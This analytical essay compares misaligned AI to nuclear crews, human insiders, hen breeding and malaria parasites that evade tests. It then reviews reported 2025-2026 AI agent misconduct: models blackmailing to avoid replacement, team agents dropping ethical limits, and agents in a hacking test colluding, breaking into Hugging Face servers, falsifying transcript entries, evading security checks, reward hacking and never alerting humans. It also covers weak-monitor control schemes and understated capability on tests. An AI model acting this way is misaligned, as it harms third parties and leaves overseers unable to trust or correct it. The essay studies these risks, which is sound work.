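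In Perrow's account of interactive complexity, small failures combine only by chance, but a very capable agent could look for the combinations that served its goal. Nuclear history provides no evidence about this, because no command has had to restrain a crew that understood its weapons far better than the people who designed them.

Economists have since begun to study the problem. In one model by Bergemann and his co-authors, a weak monitor oversees a stronger AI system. The monitor knows the stronger system's bias, but it does not know the correct action and cannot do the work itself. If the monitor sets the stronger system's rewards freely, it can cancel that bias, but it will steer the system toward its own preferences, so the human suffers from the monitor's bias instead.

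The economists would make the monitor choose the stronger system's reward from a fixed menu. Each reward cancels one particular bias and makes two extreme actions tempting to a system with any other bias. If the monitor misreports the bias to get its own way, the stronger system will sometimes take an extreme action, and the monitor loses more from that than it gains from the rest of the result. The monitor therefore does best by reporting honestly, and the stronger system then does exactly what the human wants. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's own bias.

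This answers the claim that a weak principal can never control a strong agent, but only under generous assumptions, including that the monitor knows the stronger system's bias exactly. If the monitor misjudged that bias by 0.05, on a scale where correct actions run from 0 to 1, the stronger system would take an extreme action about 5 percent of the time. That might be tolerable in setting prices, but not if the extreme action were a missile launch. The economists call their examples deliberately stylized.

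Another of their results, which is less encouraging, concerns tests in which a system can understate its capability but not overstate it. If more capable systems are less biased, such tests can help the designer decide how much freedom to give each one. If they are more biased, the tests don't help, and the designer can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

### Corporations and superintelligence

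Some people think corporations have already given the world experience with powerful agents that do not share humanity's goals. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has observed that these people draw very different lessons. Some want to restrain or abolish corporations, and others think that if corporations have made people richer, a misaligned AI might not be so bad. A third group hopes to control AI with the methods that have worked on corporations.

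Yudkowsky argues that corporations lack most of the properties that would be so dangerous in a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. Corporations outperform individuals mainly on work that many people can share. Boeing's engineers can design a much better airliner together than any of them could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its best player. A corporation also cannot think faster than its members or redesign their minds, and its executives often put their own interests first.

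Miles made part of this argument with a simple simulation, in which each member of a group suggests an idea and the group uses the best one. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of a hundred ideas will then average about 150, and the best of a thousand only about 165. Miles quoted smaller gains, but with the same pattern. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the group can recognize its best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion with the help of a move that a commentator took for a mistake. A committee of human players would probably have rejected that move.

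Corporations can do an enormous amount of work, but they react slowly, and Miles considers this slowness a major reason governments can control them. Nuclear oversight has also depended on having time. Sandia's engineers spent about sixteen years persuading officials to take unsafe weapons off alert, and they succeeded partly because no weapon exploded in the meantime. An AI system that could do serious harm within minutes would tie a failure much more closely to its consequences, and the record of civilian control understates the danger of such tight coupling.

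The objection is strongest against the argument that AI will be safe because corporations have been. It is weaker against a comparison with nuclear crews, because that comparison does not depend on the crews being superintelligent. The violation at Malmstrom and its cover-up took only ordinary human abilities. If overseers could miss them, they have little reason to expect that a system better at concealment will be easier to oversee.

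## Other precedents for a component with its own goals

A self-interested military unit is one possible precedent for a misaligned AI system, though not necessarily the closest. People have also compared such systems to corporations, disloyal employees, animals shaped by evolution or breeding, and germs that become resistant to treatment.

An ideal precedent would be a component with its own goals, acquired because some process selected or rewarded them. It could hide those goals and adapt to safeguards, and it would work inside the system with granted authority. It would also have a detailed record of past cases, because the record determines how much anyone can learn from the precedent, though not how close the resemblance is.

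### Insiders and spies

In security, an "insider" is someone with authorized access who could misuse it. Bunn and Sagan reported in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that an insider committed or helped commit every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch plant south of Moscow, committed one of the first well-documented thefts. He had worked there loyally for more than 25 years, and his duties included weighing and accounting for highly enriched uranium, according to *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. In 1992, Russian prices rose much faster than his salary. After reading a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, he decided to steal about as much.

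Smirnov explained his method in a 1996 Frontline television interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title has the wrong first name. The plant expected to lose about 3 percent of its uranium in processing and wrote it off. By working carefully, Smirnov lost less than that, and he found that he could keep about 1 percent a month without causing a discrepancy in the accounts. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small vial, which he carried home through exits that had no radiation detectors. After three and a half months he had 1,538 grams. If his percentages are right, about 44 kilograms a month passed through his laboratory, and a thief could have taken up to 1.3 kilograms a month without exceeding the expected loss.

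The plant's accounting worked as designed, but it relied on figures that Smirnov supplied, and he knew how large a discrepancy the plant allowed. The police caught him only because he was standing at a railway station with neighbors whom they suspected of stealing batteries. An AI system that knew which anomalies its monitors ignored would have a similar opportunity to avoid detection.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001, adapted to efforts to catch him. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes how he searched the FBI's case files for his own name. He stopped spying in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for a spy. In 1999 he came across the investigation into his own spying, which was mistakenly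 pursuing a CIA officer, and warned the Russians about it.

The inspector general did not consider Hanssen a "master spy". Hanssen had deposited much of the Soviet money in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The computer system's logs could have revealed his improper searches, but the FBI reviewed them only after an allegation. This is partly reassuring, because ordinary checks might have caught him. It also makes his long success weak evidence of how well an insider could evade an organization that used its controls.

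Bunn and Sagan write that nuclear organizations underestimate insiders partly because many security managers have backgrounds in engineering and safety, where they learned to protect against accidents and natural disasters rather than people who study the defenses. These managers may assume that a system is secure once it blocks the routes its designers thought of, but an insider can watch the system at work and look for another route.

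Some of their cases involve whole units rather than rogue individuals. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the guard contractor told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings mock attackers would target. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so that nobody could score a hit on them. The contractor received "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. Its managers gamed a measure, much as the launch officers at Malmstrom did.

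Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, call the insider risk from AI models in government "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose. They reason that insider risk requires only authorized access and a damaging action, with or without malice. AI models now have access to classified networks, and some have taken harmful actions in research settings. Pistillo and his co-authors, who work at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in actual use.

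The claim is convincing as a description of the possible damage, but a definition that ignores motive cannot establish that the same remedies will work. Agencies vet people partly by examining their past, which did not help with Smirnov, who became a thief after decades of honest work. An AI model has no such past, but a developer can test copies of it thousands of times, which an employer cannot do with an engineer.

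*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with British guidance on human insiders. The comparison revealed that the safety case had considered sabotage by a misaligned AI system but not the risk that the system might give an outsider access to the company's data, which is a standard concern about employees.

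Insiders are a poor precedent for where an AI system's goals come from, because neither Smirnov's employer nor Hanssen's created his goal by rewarding it. Smirnov's motive came from inflation. The inspector general thought that the flaws Hanssen brought to the FBI probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there.

### Evolution and breeding

Evolution is the usual precedent for a process that produces goals different from what it selects for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that evolution selects organisms roughly for how well they pass on their genes, yet it produced human brains, which pursue their own aims. People who use contraception, for example, act directly against what evolution selected for. In a footnote, the paper says its authors do not expect the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny". According to *Scheming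 AIs* (2023), one weakness is that evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn values, so it does not select the values themselves.

Selective breeding may be a better comparison. A forum post, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, argues that breeders control their animals' environment, just as developers choose a model's training text and tasks. Breeders also have a purpose and can notice when the results do not serve it.

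Egg farming is a well-studied example. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than twenty years of selection in one commercial line of hens raised egg production significantly. Over the same period, deaths from aggressive pecking and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold, though nobody had wanted more aggressive hens. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop also tend to harm their neighbors, so breeding from them can lower the total number of eggs.

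Suppose, for illustration, that nine gentle hens share a cage and each lays 250 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 20 more than she otherwise would but makes each of her cage-mates lay 5 fewer. In any mixed cage, the aggressive hens each lay 25 more eggs than the gentle ones, so a breeder who picks the best layers will always pick aggressive birds. Once all nine are aggressive, each lays only 230, so selecting on accurate counts of each hen's eggs has reduced the cage's output from 2,250 eggs to 2,070.

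The geneticist William Muir changed how he selected hens, housing families together in nine-bird cages and keeping or rejecting each family according to how the whole group performed. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that mortality in his line fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens living alone, which had no cage-mates to attack them. The nuclear record contains no result this clear. The Air Force also changed what it rewarded after the cheating at Malmstrom, but it had no comparison group and changed many other things at once.

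Breeding chickens for one trait can change their temperament in ways a breeder could not predict from that trait alone. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites work in which selection for more eggs made hens more aggressive, but also studies that link selection for body weight or efficient use of feed with less aggression. Developers have a similar problem when they try to infer an AI system's learned goals from its reward function.

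Breeding is a much weaker precedent for concealment, because a farmer can see how many hens have died. *Scheming AIs* has to use a hypothetical case to illustrate a component that hides its aims during selection, in which people deliberately maximize the spread of their genes to gain power for something else they value. *Genes did misalignment first* discusses a real biological case, genetic elements that spread even though they harm the organism that carries them. Like human insiders, these elements act from within, but they do not plan, and nobody entrusted them with anything.

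### Parasites that escape a test

Antibiotic resistance is the best-known example of disease organisms adapting to safeguards. Malaria is a closer parallel to concealment, because some malaria parasites have evolved to escape the test for them.

The standard rapid test for *Plasmodium falciparum*, a common and deadly malaria parasite, detects a protein called HRP2. Some parasites have lost the gene that makes it. The test may still detect them because it also reacts to a similar protein, HRP3, but it can miss parasites that have lost both genes. Patients whose parasites are detected receive treatment, while a patient with a false negative may go untreated, and mosquitoes can then spread the parasite to other people. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* explains that heavy use of the test, followed by treatment, therefore favors parasites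 without the genes.

Suppose that 1 percent of infections are undetectable, and that testing and treatment stop a share *c* of the detectable ones before they spread. If the two kinds otherwise spread equally well, each round of transmission multiplies the ratio of undetectable to detectable infections by 1/(1 − *c*). Undetectable infections become the majority after seven rounds if *c* is 50 percent, and after three if it is 80 percent. In this simple model, a more effective program selects faster for parasites that the tests miss. Real parasites may spread more slowly without the genes, and a person can carry both kinds at once, so the actual pace could be quite different.

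By 2023, 40 of 47 countries surveyed had reported such deletions, and false-negative rates had reached 80 percent in the worst-affected places, according to *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*. In a Tanzanian study, *Diagnostic challenges of histidine-rich protein 2-based rapid diagnostic tests*, the rapid test detected 24 of 43 samples that lacked only the HRP2 gene and none of the 19 that lacked both genes. These 19 also contained fewer parasites than normal samples, so the missing genes may not explain every failure, but microscopy detected parasites in 15 of them. A second rapid test of the same kind would presumably have missed all 19, which is the common-mode failure Sagan warned about.

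According to *Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions among patients*, the World Health Organization recommends switching to a test for a different protein once deletions cause at least 5 percent of results to be false negatives. Health services have been slow to adopt some of the alternatives because those tests are less sensitive. They have to choose between a more sensitive test that parasites are evolving to escape and a less sensitive one that still works on all of them.

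A malaria parasite has no goal and does not know that anyone is testing for it, so something can work like deception without any intention behind it. A developer who keeps retraining or discarding models that fail a particular test could end up with models that pass it for the wrong reason. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) draws related lessons from antibiotics. Doctors try to avoid unnecessary exposure because weak doses can favor resistant bacteria, and researchers breed resistance in laboratories to learn what to expect. The paper notes that AI agents, unlike bacteria, can reason about what will happen next, so it suggests insurgents hiding in a larger population as an alternative comparison.

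### Closest in what respect

The table applies the criteria to all four precedents. The judgments are rough, especially where the entry is "partly".

| Criterion | Self-interested unit | Insider or spy | Evolution and breeding | Evolving parasites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has goals of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes, in animals | No |
| Selection or reward produced them | Partly | Seldom | Yes | Produced traits, not goals |
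| Can hide them | Yes | Yes | Little evidence | Escapes detection without intent |
| Adapts to safeguards | Yes | Yes, by planning | Little evidence | Yes, by selection |
| Has granted authority | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Record to learn from | Few cases, partly secret | More cases, many secret | Large, with experiments | Large, with measured rates |

The self-interested unit is the only precedent that meets every criterion at least partly. This is the best argument for calling it the closest one, but it assumes that the criteria are equally important. The hens are more informative than the Air Force about why training produces unwanted goals, because Muir could change the selection rule and measure the result. The cases of Smirnov and Hanssen are more useful for deciding how much access to give a system that may already be disloyal.

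Whether the insider or the unit is the better precedent depends largely on how many components share the goal. Security planners usually prepare for one disloyal person among loyal colleagues. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which no nuclear security expert rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible, although conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database. If a company runs many copies of one misaligned model, a unit whose members share an interest is a better precedent than a lone thief.

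The record of insider cases is also incomplete. Bunn and Sagan found only a modest number of serious nuclear cases and thought that secrecy probably concealed others. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety accidents, but in 2014 they had no comparable system for security incidents. The known cases also overrepresent people who were caught. Smirnov, for example, might not have been caught if he had taken a later train.

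The two literatures overlap because Bunn and Sagan trace many insider failures to the organization around the insider. They cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or coworkers, but the organizations had ignored the signs. Colleagues may keep quiet to avoid trouble, or because the person will soon transfer and be someone else's responsibility.

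## What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Historians of nuclear weapons must infer motives from incomplete and sometimes altered files. Researchers who study AI agents can often read the agents' written reasoning, although it may not match how the agents made their decisions. They can also repeat a situation with one detail changed. Since 2025 they have documented misconduct in staged tests and in an attack on a real company. These records help show whether AI systems behave like Sagan's self-interested units, but the same misconduct can have different causes.

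| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Displaced goal | The system pursues its score in place of the task's purpose, and its behavior changes when the scoring changes |
| Stable goal of its own | The system pursues the same end across unrelated tasks and instructions, even when this lowers its score |
| Badly specified task | The misconduct stops once someone repairs the task or the instructions |

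A system may hide any of these, a shortcut as readily as a long-held aim, so a false record does not establish what the system was trying to achieve.

### Harmless goals under threat

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI systems could become insider threats. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where each could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. The companies gave the models only harmless business goals. In some versions, the model then learned that a newer one would replace it. In others, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal.

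Models from every developer acted against their companies in at least some trials when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, according to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. The best-known scenario first appeared in a document that Anthropic released with its Claude 4 models. Emails in the scenario implied that the engineer in charge of replacing the model was having an affair, according to the description Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer.

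A chart in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) shows a problem wherever agents faced a goal conflict, a threat of replacement, or both, and no problem where they faced neither. Nobody can make the same comparison for the Cold War by, for example, repeating the 1960s without McNamara's proposal to cut the airborne alert. Still, the result resembles Strategic Air Command's secrecy about its Thule flights.

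The experimenters supplied the business goals, so a model that resisted a change of direction was holding on to an assignment its company no longer wanted, which is close to goal displacement. Responses to the threat of replacement are harder to interpret, because a model might have been protecting its assigned work or its own continued operation. Neither motive would show that the model would carry the same goal into an unrelated job. But the misconduct occurred in models from every developer, which is a reason to doubt that one company's model would reliably guard against another's.

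The experiment is also weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed the harmless alternatives. An employee who could object to a supervisor might never consider blackmail, and the same may be true of a model.

### When several agents share the work

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of well-behaved agents keeps its members in line. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

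In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. One of these, to raise a regional bank's profits, resembled the case that led to Countrywide Financial's settlement over discriminatory lending. Another task was to write software that recommended news articles, some of them fake but popular. The last was to write a policy on which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

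Teams built from Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published rules of conduct less closely. Single agents refused more of the tasks, but refusals accounted for only about 22 percent of the difference in conduct. Because an AI model had graded the consultancy proposals, the researchers also had people rate 74 of them without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38. The AI grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger gap.

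The division of labor explains much of the difference. A single agent handled the whole consultancy proposal and always considered its ethics. In a team, agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, usually did not. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. These warnings were lost even though no agent had a career to protect, whereas in Sagan's account warnings are lost because someone has an interest in suppressing them.

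On the software teams, an agent needed a colleague's approval for its work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one case, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumed someone else was responsible for ethics, much as Sagan's theory of redundancy predicts for people. They also found that simple measures that added review did not close the gap.

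Shared blind spots cannot fully explain these failures, because the same model behaved better alone. But the model still mattered a great deal, as the teams' disadvantage nearly disappeared in two of the three settings when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

| Setting | How far teams fell behind in conduct, Opus 4.1 | How far teams fell behind in conduct, Opus 4.5 |
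|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap between the two was just as large. An older Claude model, Sonnet 4, also showed a large gap. Two OpenAI models mostly did not, GPT-4.1 because it scored poorly even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini because it had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. Rearranging the consultancy into 90 different structures made little difference, which suggests that reorganizing the team is unlikely to solve the problem.

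The researchers deliberately built a conflict between profit and ethics into the tasks, but single agents handled the same conflict better than the teams did. The results can be explained without assuming that any agent had a hidden aim or made a false report. The teams displaced the goal by dividing it, because each agent pursued its own part of the work and most of them left the ethical limits to someone else.

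### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In less than a week, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and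 datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not mainly need the answers to the test. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and disqualify a flag obtained in a forbidden way. They hoped Hugging Face's files would help them understand and fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The two accounts are partly compatible,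 since many agents had both motives and the investigators often found them hard to separate.

OpenAI was not using a scorer that read those records, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. They attacked a company partly to defeat a safeguard that did not exist. This is good evidence of a displaced goal. The test was supposed to measure whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw, but many of the agents pursued a passing grade after concluding that their flaw could not be exploited. Missile officers at Malmstrom had also pursued a score at the expense of what it measured, although they could have passed honestly.

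The agents understood they were breaking the rules, since their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed more restraint. One declined to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that suggested it complied. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack took part.

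No agent alerted a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Unlike the sailors on the carriers the Berkeley group studied, OpenAI's agents apparently recognized no duty to speak up about a danger.

### Loyalty to other agents

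Some agents gave up their own chances of passing in order to help the rest. They ran risky experiments on the testing system, which ended several of their runs. Agents acting as recruiters sought out others with little time left and pressured them. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but it agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to.

Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had not expected this altruism when she joined the investigation. A commenter on her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and secrecy useful. That could explain most of the campaign, but not why an agent abandoned its own task so that others might pass theirs.

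The campaign also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. A military unit's interests similarly persist after its officers transfer, so the group resembles Sagan's units more closely than any single agent did.

Still, the sacrifices are weaker evidence of a stable common goal than they first appear. Many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments withdrew from its own trial to protect its score. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it thinks they extended this habit to unapproved channels. The investigators studied only one kind of test and did not examine whether the agents' conduct was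 part of a broader pattern.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The agents fell well short of the perfect cooperation that Yudkowsky expected from copies of a very advanced system. They repeated one another's work, interfered with shared files and argued about who was in charge. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. But they avoided the main risk that human conspirators face, because an agent could invite hundreds of others to break the rules with almost no chance that any of them would report it.

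### What the agents hid, and from whom

At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' transcripts were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

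Unlike whoever altered the evidence at Malmstrom in 1962, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than their superiors. They discussed their plans in written reasoning that OpenAI could read, and the investigators found little sign that they tried to deceive people at OpenAI. But the agents often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks, and a few attached misleading descriptions to files they used against Hugging Face.

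Cotra thinks the agents could easily have deceived human investigators if they had tried. That is conjecture, because the agents had not managed to erase past entries by July 13, when the period under investigation ended. But a false entry meant for a machine can also mislead a person who later reads the record.

OpenAI had also missed warnings that nobody hid. In late June, its staff traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The early warning about the Davis-Besse reactor had been missed in a similar way.

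### Impossible tasks and learned habits

OpenAI attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. This explanation is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident, but also to the freak event that he thought owners prefer to blame. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* reports that OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and named four patterns of misalignment behind it.

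The impossible tasks clearly mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to participate if OpenAI let them reason for longer. Repairing the test might have prevented the attack, as the bad-specification explanation predicts.

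However, the rule against other methods was clear, and the agents understood it. An impossible task explains why they were under pressure but not why they broke into another company's systems instead of giving up. The best evidence for why they did that comes from their training.

OpenAI reviewed that training after the incident and found that it had sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original anyway, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its tools could not do this. It gave itself additional control over the computer, changed the time and earned a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns its reward in an unintended way.

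Cheating became more common over the training runs behind the main model. In one of those runs, attempts to explore off-limits systems also increased. The overall rate of unauthorized communication in that run stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns to cheat on its training tasks will also misbehave in other ways. These trends are consistent with cheating leading to other misconduct, but training also rewarded some of that misconduct directly, so the model may have learned each kind separately. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one on tasks with the loopholes and one on tasks without them, and compare them on tasks where neither had been rewarded for cheating. Muir's experiments with hens compared selection rules in much the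 same way. In OpenAI's own explanation of the message board, a habit did spread, but it began as approved cooperation rather than cheating.

After the incident, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software that customers use and tested how often it would compromise off-limits systems. In preliminary experiments, the tendency fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. This is evidence against the model having a fixed goal that it pursues regardless of its instructions. The result is also consistent with a model that behaves well when its surroundings suggest that someone is watching, as guards may do in a mock attack. OpenAI ran the experiments and had an interest in the result, so outside researchers should repeat them.

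Cotra is much more alarmed. She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacking that researchers knew about six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents could be capable of secretly maintaining their own operation inside an AI company. This is her personal view, and it depends on forecasts that capabilities will keep improving very quickly and that future agents will be more ambitious and deceptive. The incident supports her concern about scale and cooperation better than her forecast that agents will try to deceive people.

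### Who read the transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This was a little like asking launch officers at Malmstrom to investigate the cheating there, though the investigators did check some of the work by hand. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of lying but could not rule it out.

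The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, were also under pressure. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free access to its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the worry probably made the report milder if it had any effect. The effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to predict, because they thought it might have made the agents' motives look better than they were and exaggerated how well the agents worked together.
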